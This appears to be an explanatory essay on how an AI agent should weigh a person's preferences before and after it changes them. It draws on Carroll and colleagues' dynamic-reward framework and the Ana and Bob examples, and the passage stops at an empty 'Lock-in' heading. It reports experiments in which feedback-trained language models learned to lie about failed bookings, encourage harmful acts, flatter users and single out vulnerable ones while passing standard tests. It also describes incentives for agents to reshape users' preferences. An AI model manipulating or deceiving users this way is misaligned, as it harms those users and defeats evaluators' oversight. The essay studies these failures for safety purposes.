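# Comparing preference strength across states the agent itself would create

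## The choice problem and a worked example

An agent that acts on someone's behalf can sometimes change what that person wants. It then has to judge whether she would be better satisfied with the new preferences than with the old ones. Her preferences don't provide that comparison. They determine how much she wants one thing relative to the other things she wants, but not whether she wants it more than another person wants something, and for this purpose the person she would become counts as another person.

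Economists have known versions of the problem since at least 1953, when John Harsanyi wrote about welfare under changing tastes. He had to assume that a person's utility can be compared before and after the change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) applies the problem to decisions about one's own life, such as whether to adopt a child when becoming a parent would probably change how much one values time with friends. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that serves a user. In its example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and Alice eats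 badly and ends up truly satisfied. Deciding whether the assistant did well requires weighing the horror Alice would have felt at the start against her satisfaction at the end.

### Measuring what Ana wants

Ana is a musician whose assistant can either leave her preferences alone or turn her into a keen gardener. Four outcomes are possible. In A, she stays a musician and plays in a city orchestra. In B, she stays a musician and plays in a chamber group, which is what happens if the assistant does nothing. In C, she becomes a gardener and lives in a country town that has an amateur orchestra. In D, she becomes a gardener and lives on a remote farm. The example therefore involves two versions of Ana, the unchanged one who loves music and the changed one who loves gardening.

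A utility function gives each outcome a number such that, when a person compares gambles, she prefers the one with the higher expected number (the average of the outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities). Pettigrew sets out the standard way of finding these numbers, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The outcomes she likes least and most can get any two numbers, as long as the better outcome gets the larger one. For each outcome in between, we find the gamble on these two extremes that she thinks is exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. If the gamble gives her the best outcome with probability p, the utility of the outcome in between is p times the top number plus (1 − p) times the bottom number.

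The unchanged version of Ana likes the city orchestra (A) most and the farm (D) least, so A gets 10 and D gets 0. If she finds the chamber group (B) exactly as good as a 90% chance of the orchestra and a 10% chance of the farm, B gets 9. If she finds the country town (C) as good as a 60% chance of the orchestra and a 40% chance of the farm, C gets 6. These values make up her utility function, u. The changed version likes the farm most and the two musical careers least, and she is indifferent between those two. She finds the country town as good as a 50% chance of the farm and a 50% chance of a musical career. Her utility function is v.

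| Outcome | Which Ana exists | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: city orchestra | unchanged | 10 | 0 |
| B: chamber group (inaction) | unchanged | 9 | 0 |
| C: country town with amateur orchestra | changed | 6 | 5 |
| D: remote farm | changed | 0 | 10 |

Each version has an opinion about all four outcomes, including those in which she would not exist. For example, a musician can dread a life in which she no longer cares about music, even though she knows she would be content in it.

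The 10s and 0s at the ends were free choices. Someone who picked 100 and 0 for the unchanged version would get 100, 90, 60 and 0 for the four outcomes, and someone who picked 11 and 1 would get 11, 10, 7 and 1. All of these represent the same woman's preferences. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and then adding a constant b changes a gamble's expected utility from E to aE + b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. The converse also holds. If a person's preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory, any two utility functions that represent them differ only by such a multiplication and addition. The woman's preferences therefore don't determine the function's unit, which a sets, or its zero, which b sets.

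Pettigrew compares this with temperature. Bristol at 20°C looks twice as hot as Irkutsk at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50, so the ratio is no longer two. Ratios between differences do stay the same when the scale changes. The step down from A to C is four times the step down from A to B on every scale that fits the unchanged Ana, so that ratio is a fact about her. But there is no such fixed ratio between a step of one in u and a step of one in v. Greaves makes the same point about different people in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*: if one derives each person's utilities from that person's ranking alone, the sum across people "is not even well-defined".

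Whether a true comparison still exists depends on what one takes utility to be. Pettigrew thinks the strength of a desire is a real quantity that affects how disappointed people are, how much they hope and what risks they take, and that the gambles measure it roughly as a thermometer measures heat. On that view, there could well be a fact about whether the gardener wants her farm more than the musician wants her orchestra, even though the gambles don't reveal it. On the opposite view, utility only summarises choices between gambles, and the question has no answer until someone lays down a convention. Greaves finds a related split in the debate over Harsanyi's work. Some people won't grant that a concept has definite content without a procedure for measuring it, while others are happy to rely on introspection. Greaves holds that neither position is tenable as it stands. Whichever view is right,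 the assistant has two lists of numbers with no exchange rate between them, and it needs a rule that supplies one. Such a rule is called a normalisation. One well-known normalisation gives every utility function the same range, and another gives every utility function the same variance.

### Two ways to score the outcomes

The most obvious way to use the table is to score each outcome by the utility function of the Ana who exists in it. This gives A 10, B 9, C 5 and D 10, so the city orchestra and the farm tie.

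Adding 1 to every value of v leaves the gardener's preferences unchanged but raises D to 11, so the assistant should turn Ana into a gardener. Subtracting 1 lowers D to 9, so the assistant should leave her a musician. Whether Ana keeps her love of music depends on a constant that someone picked for convenience. The constant matters because it affects the scores of only those outcomes in which the gardener exists. Replacing v with kv + c gives D a score of 10k + c against 10 for A, so the choice of unit matters as well as the choice of zero. Outcome C never wins, whatever k and c are, because under this rule only the gardener judges the outcomes that contain a gardener, and she prefers the farm.

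The alternative is a fixed-weight sum, which adds both versions' utilities for every outcome, using weights that don't depend on which version comes to exist. With equal weights the totals are 10, 9, 11 and 10, so C, the country town, wins. It is neither version's first choice, but it is acceptable to both. Adding a constant to v now raises all four totals by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. The choice still depends heavily on the unit of v, since doubling v selects the farm and halving it selects the city orchestra.

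| Numbers for the changed version | Resulting person: A, B, C, D | Choice | Equal-weight sum: A, B, C, D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 10, 9, 5, 10 | A or D | 10, 9, 11, 10 | C |
| v + 1 | 10, 9, 6, 11 | D | 11, 10, 12, 11 | C |
| v − 1 | 10, 9, 4, 9 | A | 9, 8, 10, 9 | C |
| 2v | 10, 9, 10, 20 | D | 10, 9, 16, 20 | D |
| v ÷ 2 | 10, 9, 2.5, 5 | A | 10, 9, 8.5, 5 | A |

The country town wins only if one unit of v is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 units of u. Below that range the orchestra wins, and above it the farm wins. Doubling v has the same effect as doubling the weight on the changed version, so "equal weights" sounds fairer than it is and has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

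The best-known argument for adding utilities is Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem, which Greaves restates for a fixed population. Suppose that each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that the overall ranking does too. Suppose also that whenever one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and that it is strictly better overall if it is also strictly better for someone. Then a sum of the individuals' utilities can represent the overall ranking, provided one picks the right scale for each person. Because of this proviso, as Greaves accepts, the theorem supports only a weighted sum of well-being, even if utility faithfully measures each person's well-being, and it doesn't supply the weights.

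The theorem can be applied to Ana by treating her two versions as a population of two, each with a ranking of all four outcomes. A defender of scoring by the resulting person will object to counting both versions. If Ana is living happily on a farm, they will argue, nobody in that world minds the lack of an orchestra, so the musician's complaint shouldn't count there. The reply is that the musician exists now, and that the assistant's own action is the only reason nobody minds. Both positions are reasonable, and comparing the numbers can't settle the disagreement.

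Pettigrew's own rule falls between the two. It takes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, but for each possible course of events it counts only the selves who exist in it. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently assigns a utility of 3 to the police job and 5 to the conservation job. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then assign 10 to the police job and 1 to the conservation job. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. Suppose we ignore her past selves and give weight α to her present self and 1 − α to her future self. The police job then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

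The present Aneri exists whichever job she chooses, but the police-officer Aneri exists only if she takes the police job, so this rule also depends on where the zero of the police officer's utility scale is set. With α at 0.8, the police job scores 4.4 and loses. Adding 5 to both of the police officer's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged but raises the job's score to 5.4, and it wins. Pettigrew answers that all the selves must be put on a common scale before averaging. That is right, but the whole difficulty is then finding the scale.

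### Other people and other moral theories

Two older problems have the same gap. The first is comparing the strength of different people's preferences. A government choosing between free access to wilderness, which Caro wants, and free access to libraries, which Don wants, needs to know how much each cares. Their separate rankings don't show this. Harsanyi proposed that an observer can form what Pettigrew calls empathetic preferences, such as preferring to be Ben in one situation over being Camille in another. If the observer can also judge gambles over such pairs of person and situation, the measuring procedure above yields a single scale for everyone.

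Pettigrew doubts that this works better between versions of one person, even though people presumably know themselves better than they know their friends. People worry most about cases where the later self is hardest to imagine. For example, someone without children may be unable to judge whether losing a job now is worse than being a parent whose child loses one. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that people can't make such judgements. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising the comparison problem for selves.

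The second problem is moral uncertainty. Someone unsure whether the right moral theory is about rights or happiness might weigh each theory's verdict by how likely she thinks the theory is to be true. To do that, she has to know how much is at stake according to each theory, which philosophers call an intertheoretic comparison. The arithmetic is the same as for the fixed-weight sum, with probabilities as the weights. Adding a constant to one theory's values doesn't change what she ought to do, but multiplying them can. This case is simpler in one respect than the one about different people, because only one person is doing the weighing, so there is no bargaining and there are no threats to guard against. It differs from Ana's case because she thinks one of the theories is correct, while nobody need think that either Ana the musician or Ana the gardener has the correct preferences.

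Both analogies break down because the assistant's own act determines which utility function Ana comes to have. Caro and Don both exist whichever policy the government picks, and in ordinary moral uncertainty the theories keep their probabilities whatever the person does. Carroll and colleagues note the same difference between their problem and standard planning with several objectives. In their problem, the objectives that should be used to evaluate a course of events may depend on that course of events.

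Scoring by the resulting person is harder than using the fixed-weight sum because it requires comparing zeros as well as units, and the measuring procedure supplies neither. Suppose somebody found the true exchange rate between u and v, so that the assistant knew how a gain to the gardener compares with a gain to the musician. That would be enough for the fixed-weight sum. It would not break the tie between A and D under scoring by the resulting person, because that tie depends on how well off the gardener is on her farm compared with how well off the musician is in her orchestra. Adding a constant to v changes the musician's level without changing any of her gains or losses. Errors in the comparison also affect the assistant's incentives. An official who gets the comparison between Caro and Don wrong will favour one of them unfairly, while an assistant that gets Ana wrong has a reason to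 replace her with someone who scores better.

### Rewards, policies and doing nothing

In machine learning, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which scores what an agent does, either step by step or over a whole history of states and actions. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the standard set-up, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything in her that affects how she evaluates the agent's actions. They also let the agent's actions change that state, which can take two forms in Ana's case.

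Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as what a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if applied to that person in their present state. The method's scores have a unit and a zero, so a developer who ran it once on the musician and once on the gardener could subtract one set of scores from the other, but that wouldn't make the two sets comparable. Carroll and colleagues say that adding up rewards from different selves assumes such a comparison makes sense, that this assumption is contested, and that they try to stay neutral on it.

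Whether an agent has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy as the baseline, under which the agent always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the ways her reward function could develop, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

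For Ana, inaction leads to B. If the assistant finds her a place in the city orchestra, it moves her to A and improves her life by her own lights without influencing her preferences. With the table's original numbers, scoring by the resulting person creates no influence incentive, since one of its two best policies leaves her a musician. Adding any positive constant to v, however small, would create one. The equal-weight sum creates an influence incentive even with the original numbers, because its best outcome is the country town. The definition of influence doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do. If a season in the city orchestra happened to put Ana off music, that would count as influence even if the assistant had only been trying to get her a job.

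Outside a toy example, it can be hard to say what counts as doing nothing. Researchers who study how social media feeds affect users have compared those feeds with reverse chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which argues for limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, lets the baseline vary with the setting. Minimal intervention may be the right baseline in some settings, but a teaching system may be more fairly compared with a human tutor, whose job includes changing what pupils care about.

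The numbers also leave out how the change comes about. Carroll and colleagues give two examples with identical numbers, in which the agent can either influence a person or do nothing. In one, the agent can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who will then want more conspiracy theories. In the other, it can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, into a workout, after which she is glad it nudged her. Most people will want to protect Bob's original preferences, and many will favor the preferences Diana has once she is energetic, but any formula that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both cases. Ana's table would likewise be the same whether the assistant had given her a packet of seeds for her birthday or spent a year quietly disparaging her playing.

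## Scoring outcomes by the person who results

The main argument for scoring an outcome by the preferences of the person who exists in it is that she will have to live with it. Carroll and colleagues find a similar view in the work of the philosopher Krister Bykvist, who holds that people facing a decision should consider who they could become and how each of those future selves would judge the world she lived in. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply a related test to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. They consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves the person better off by her own later judgement.

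Later judgement may also be better informed. After five years of gardening, Ana knows what the work is like, while the musician has only imagined it. People also often refine what they want over time. That would justify letting the last version of a person judge her whole history, including the years before she changed.

Both arguments assume that the later judge is trustworthy, which is doubtful when the agent produced her. Pettigrew has objected to Paul and Sunstein's test for this reason, arguing that a nudge that manipulates someone into having different preferences can pass it.

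### Real-time reward and final reward

Carroll and colleagues make the rule precise with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set S of world states, a set A of actions, a transition function and a single reward function. The DR-MDP adds a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states, each with its own reward function.

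At step t, the world is in state sₜ, the person is in cognitive state θₜ, and the agent takes action aₜ. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each combination of world state and cognitive state at the next step, so an action can change the person as well as the world. R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. Every θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state, because otherwise the model couldn't express the musician's dread of the farm.

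An agent that plans over H steps (its horizon) can then maximise the expected value of either of these sums, where t runs from 0 to H − 1:

Real-time reward = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Final reward = Σ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Real-time reward and final reward differ only in who scores the steps. Under real-time reward, the person as she is at each step scores that step, while under final reward, the person as she is at the end scores all of them.

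Developers already use training methods that resemble these objectives, although the match depends on simplifying assumptions. When a company uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks in a feed, each click comes from the user as she is at that moment, so the system roughly maximises real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is closer to final reward, because annotators compare responses after reading them. An annotator's verdict therefore reflects any change a response has made to her opinions, so flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information can all make her more likely to prefer it.

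Carroll and colleagues argue that the most natural way to make a single reward function depend on the person's cognitive state is the same as using real-time reward. Treating the cognitive state as one more fact about the world might seem to avoid choosing which version of the person should judge each step, but this method makes that choice without giving a reason.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

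In the example of Bob, the agent can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or keeps him one if he already is. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at 100. We can borrow the scores for doing nothing from Diana's case, which has the same structure and where Carroll and colleagues give 10 for the person in the original state and −100 for the changed person.

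Under real-time reward, the original Bob judges the first exposure, because he hasn't changed yet. The converted Bob judges all the later ones.

| Step | Who judges the exposure | Its reward | Total if the agent always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original Bob | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | converted Bob | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | converted Bob | 100 | 100 | 30 |
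| 4 | converted Bob | 100 | 200 | 40 |

Over H steps, conversion earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, and inaction earns 10H. Conversion earns more when H is at least 3, so an agent that plans three or more steps ahead converts Bob immediately, while one that plans only one or two steps ahead leaves him alone.

Final reward removes even this delay. Suppose the horizon is a single step. If the agent shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the converted Bob looks back on the exposure and gives it 100. If the agent does nothing, the original Bob gives that 10. The penalty of 100 is no longer counted, because the original Bob, who would have objected to the exposure, no longer exists when the scoring happens. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

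A committed defender of real-time reward can accept the result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob will be far more satisfied as a conspiracy theorist than he is now, so our discomfort is a prejudice against his new interests. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument assumes a shared scale and assumes that a person's good over time is the sum of her good at each moment. Both assumptions are contested.

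The result in Bob's case depends heavily on the shared scale. If we subtract 95 from both of the converted Bob's values, he gives 5 to conspiracy theories and −195 to inaction, and his preferences stay the same. But each step after conversion now earns at most 5, compared with 10 for leaving him alone, so neither real-time nor final reward favours converting him at any horizon.

Another example in the appendix is a stronger objection to real-time reward. A person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 to inaction and 20 to being influenced. Both versions of her would rather be left alone, but an agent maximising real-time reward influences her at every step except the last, because every outcome scores higher while she is in the changed state. The second set of scores is the first plus 20. Adding a constant doesn't change which gambles a person prefers,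 so by that standard test the two versions have the same preferences. The agent overrides a wish they share in order to gain the extra 20 points.

The 20 may stand for something real. Perhaps the influence cheers her up, and everything in her life goes better afterwards. In that case, it isn't obvious that the agent should hold back. Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect her autonomy, since all her versions agree and any comparison between them ought to be hers to make. Her choices can't show whether the 20 measures an improvement in her life or only reflects how somebody set up the scale.

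Raising the original Bob's −100 would not settle the comparison. The number may be too small. If he really objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one, and conversion would then never score higher. But Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If the original Bob may raise his numbers to block conversion, the converted Bob may raise his to secure it, and the original Bob then has to raise his again. The escalation has no end, because neither man's preferences limit how large his numbers can be.

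### What a longer horizon does

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1, that covers Bob's case. It applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the result of every action is certain. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_u (unchanged) and θ_v (changed), and starts in θ_u. The agent can change her only by taking one particular action in a state it can reach, and she can't change back.

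Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial state of the world, s_v the state right after the change, and Π_u the set of policies that never change her. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s_v, θ_v) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_u) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ in Π_u. Then, for a long enough horizon H, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

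In the proof, the agent takes a fixed number of steps to change her and incurs a fixed loss in doing so. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, compared with any policy that leaves her unchanged, so its total gain eventually exceeds the loss. Since the problem is finite, a single horizon is long enough for the agent to beat every policy that doesn't change her.

The numbers in Ana's table can be read as rewards per year. If the assistant gets her into the city orchestra, the reward is 10 a year for H years. This example assumes that if it moves her to the farm, she spends the first year as a homesick musician, which scores 0, and is a gardener every year after that. With the original numbers, the farm then yields 10 a year, so it never makes up for the first year. Adding 1 to v raises this to 11 a year, and the farm wins if the assistant plans at least 12 years ahead (121 against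 120). If only 0.1 is added, the farm still wins, but the assistant has to plan at least 102 years ahead. So under real-time reward, an agent that plans far enough ahead will remake someone for an arbitrarily small difference in level.

The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. They don't cover Bob, who goes back to normal when the agent stops, although his numbers follow the same pattern. Still, they cover many changes we'd worry about, such as those that are hard to bring about and hard to undo.

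The theorem is a reason to consider keeping agents short-sighted, which does help with some kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes fifty conversations, an agent trained on episodes of ten will never learn to do it. Other kinds are possible within a short horizon, but the agent doesn't gain enough before the horizon ends to make up for the reward it loses by influencing the person, as with Bob at two steps.

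Clickbait is the opposite case. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. An agent that looks only one step ahead shows her clickbait. An agent with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss and shows news until the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon might also discover how to get users addicted, which a short-sighted one wouldn't have time to do.

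Sometimes neither lengthening nor shortening the horizon is safe. In another of their examples, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 6 would create an incentive to influence the user, as would shortening it from 16 to 15.

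It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected the user's session to last. If a company keeps deploying such a system and retraining it on the resulting sessions, each round improves the system's estimate of what happens after a recommendation, and the system uses that estimate to choose the next video. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough estimates, this seemingly one-step procedure converges to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. In practice, the estimates are poor and the audience keeps changing, so nobody knows how close actual systems come to that policy.

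### People who are easy to please

An agent that has to satisfy whatever preferences a person ends up with does best if she ends up with preferences that are easy to satisfy. Suppose the agent is instructed to maximise whichever utility function the person agrees to, so that for each possible function w, it is scored by w if she agrees to w. Instead of working hard to maximise the function she would agree to now, the agent can get her to agree to one on which high scores are easy to achieve.

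Carroll and colleagues give an example of this from *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook soup together. A human plays with a robot and enjoys both putting onions in pots and delivering finished soups. Her reward is the game score, plus θ for each onion and 1 − θ for each soup, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She begins at θ = 0, where she enjoys only deliveries. Doing a job makes her like it more, and each onion she handles moves θ halfway towards 1. Every soup takes three onions and one delivery, so she can get 3 points of enjoyment per soup at θ = 1 but only 1 at θ = 0. A robot maximising real-time reward therefore has an incentive to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions.

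The robot calculates that she is two points per soup better off. That's only true if a point of enjoyment means the same to the onion lover as it did to the woman who liked delivering soup. If we scale the onion lover's enjoyment down to a quarter, the robot should stop blocking the plates.

This sensitivity to scale could be a warning sign. If an agent can't affect which function the human agrees to, shifting or rescaling each candidate function makes no difference to what it does once she has chosen one. If the agent's behaviour does change, it is probably steering her. The test misses the worst case, in which the agent turns her into someone who agrees to anything it suggests. That is useful to the agent under almost any choice of scales, so its behaviour could stay the same even though it had completely manipulated her.

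Philosophers faced a related problem when they asked what makes a life go well. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes theories based on happiness, on fulfilled desires, and on things that are good for us whether or not we want them. The simplest desire theory adds up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. Parfit objects to it with a case in which someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have a supply to hand. The drug gives you no pleasure, and the desire is unpleasant only if you have to wait too long. Apart from the injections, your life goes on as before.

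Hardly anyone would think the offer is a great favour, but the adding-up theory implies that it is, because you will fulfil a very strong desire every day for the rest of your life. Real-time reward is added up in the same way. If the reward function records how strongly people want what they are getting, an agent with a cheap supply of the drug has reason to start injecting people.

Parfit responds by counting only global desires, meaning desires about one's life, or a large part of it, as a whole. Heathwood (2020) describes Parfit as favouring this global form of the theory over the summative one. Most people would rather not be addicts, even with a reliable supply, and on the global theory this preference outweighs the thousands of fulfilled morning cravings. This answer is convincing for the drug, since the addict herself probably still has that preference, but it helps less with Bob.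 Once converted, he wants the agent to always show him conspiracy theories, even at times when he has stopped believing in them. That is close to a global desire, and the agent produced it along with his other new desires.

Another reply questions whether the craving is the right kind of desire. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it appealing, and holds that only the second kind of desire bears on how well a life goes. The distinction fits Parfit's addict, who reaches for the syringe every morning and gets nothing out of it. But it doesn't rule out an agent making people genuinely enthusiastic about what it gets them to want, since the gardening Ana loves her farm and the converted Bob presumably finds his theories thrilling.

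One could also adopt antifrustrationism, the view that fulfilling a desire is never better than not having had it. A fully satisfied person then scores 0, and every frustration lowers the score. The agent gains nothing from the drug or from adding new desires. In Ana's case, we subtract 10 from both u and v, so the orchestra and the farm tie at 0 and the chamber group scores −1. But if the city orchestra has no vacancy, turning Ana into a gardener still raises the score from −1 to 0. An agent that minimises frustration will therefore replace people who are hard to satisfy just as readily as one that maximises fulfilment.

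### Experiments on influence over users

The earlier experiments used recommender systems and simulated people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which each user's preferences assign a value to every possible item. At each step the recommender shows a list, the user picks an item, and her preferences may shift in response to what she saw. The simulation took the rules for these shifts from an existing economic model of how people choose their own preferences. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly. With a random recommender, used as a stand-in for having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the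 opposite direction.

Engagement figures reflect how well the items suit the user as she is when she sees them, so a recommender can score well even after completely overwriting her preferences. The same is true of real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured how far each recommender's effects departed from shifts they considered safe, such as the changes users would have gone through without the recommender. By that measure, the reinforcement-learning recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender whose training penalised unsafe shifts.

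The simulated users' preferences changed because the designers had made them changeable. The results show what a recommender would do to people who worked like these users, but they aren't evidence about how closely real people resemble them. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause unwanted shifts in practice.

Two years later, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar question in language models. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, Llama talked to users played by another language model, the users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained Llama on those ratings. They generated about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and each conversation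 lasted only one or two turns.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every kind of situation:

- In therapy-like chats, users said they were tempted by something such as drugs, theft or violence and rewarded the model for supporting them. It learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the tool for buying tickets returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
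- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- In political chats, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user thought, including extreme views.

Not everyone in a therapy chat would reward bad advice, so the researchers also ran versions in which only some users did. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from the background information in the conversation and give harmful advice only to them, while answering everyone else appropriately. This also happened when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained on the 2% version looked no different from the original.

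The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it supplied up to three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking chats, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't limited to one small model.

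These experiments show an agent learning to get better feedback, but they mostly don't show it changing what anyone wants. The traveller in the booking chat wants a ticket throughout, and gives a thumbs up because she falsely believes she has one. In the therapy chats, the user is already tempted at the start, and these chats, like the political ones, end after a single reply. The advice chats come closest to showing a change in the person, since users who do the harmful thing have a good experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. But the researchers wrote that reaction into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

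Whether this counts as influence in the DR-MDP sense depends on what a cognitive state includes. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from feedback can't separate them. By that definition, the deceived traveller has changed, since she now scores the conversation differently. They also admit that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward function. The difference between changed beliefs and changed preferences matters a lot when comparing Ana's two versions. The traveller would withdraw her thumbs up as soon as she learned the truth, so her original preferences can still be used to judge the outcome. The gardener, however, might be just as fond of the farm after learning everything the assistant did.

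The experiments also provide little evidence about long horizons. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour wasn't noticeably more common than in the one- and two-step versions. They think this is because their training method was weak, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The experiment doesn't test that prediction or what Theorem 1 implies about patient agents.

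No real users took part, partly because it would be unethical to let a model encourage people to take drugs. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, that used human evaluators. It found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. In that study, the model changed people's opinions of answers rather than their preferences. To detect a change in preferences, an experimenter would have to ask people what they want before and after a long period of use, compare them with people who hadn't used the system, and check that the difference remains once the users know how it came about.

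## Judging by the person as she was, or as she would have become

An agent that has to please whoever Ana turns into has a reason to turn her into someone easy to please. We can remove that reason by picking a judge the agent can't produce, such as Ana as she is today or as she would have become without the agent. If the same person scores every outcome, the agent also doesn't need an exchange rate between u and v.

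The simplest version is what Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, where the person in her starting cognitive state, θ₀, scores every step:

Initial reward = Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

For Ana, only the u column counts, so the assistant finds her a place in the city orchestra. Doubling v doesn't change this choice, and neither does rescaling u, since all four scores are on the same scale. A developer gets something close to this objective by learning a model of a user's preferences once and then training a system to score well on that model over long interactions.

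But people also change without an agent's help. If Ana was going to tire of music in her forties anyway, an assistant using initial reward would still be serving the tastes she had in her twenties. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences she would have had by then under the inaction policy:

Natural-shifts reward = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

P(θₜ = θ | inaction) is the probability that she would be in cognitive state θ at step t if the agent did nothing. In the original example, inaction leaves Ana a musician, so the orchestra wins again.

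The comparison problem returns as soon as her natural future is uncertain. Suppose Ana had a 50% chance of taking up gardening on her own. Each outcome then scores half its u plus half its v, which gives 5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5 for A to D, and the country town wins. If we double v, the farm wins with 10. Natural-shifts reward is therefore a fixed-weight sum whose weights come from a forecast. Adding a constant to v still changes nothing, because the agent can't affect the forecast probabilities, but the unit of v matters again. So does a prediction that is hard to check, since the Ana who never had an assistant doesn't exist. (Counterfactual reward learning uses a similar idea: the agent adopts the reward function it would have learned under some default policy.)

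Constrained real-time reward lets the person at each step judge that step, as ordinary real-time reward does, but forbids the agent to change how her preferences develop:

Maximise Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over policies π for which P(θ₀, …, θ_(H−1) | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction)

Every possible history of Ana's preferences has to be exactly as likely as it would be if the assistant did nothing. That rules out the country town and the farm, and the orchestra beats the chamber group. But the condition is so strict that if playing in the city orchestra raised Ana's chance of losing interest in music from 1% to 2%, the assistant would have to leave her in the chamber group. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, doing nothing was the only optimal policy under this objective.

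### Lock-in

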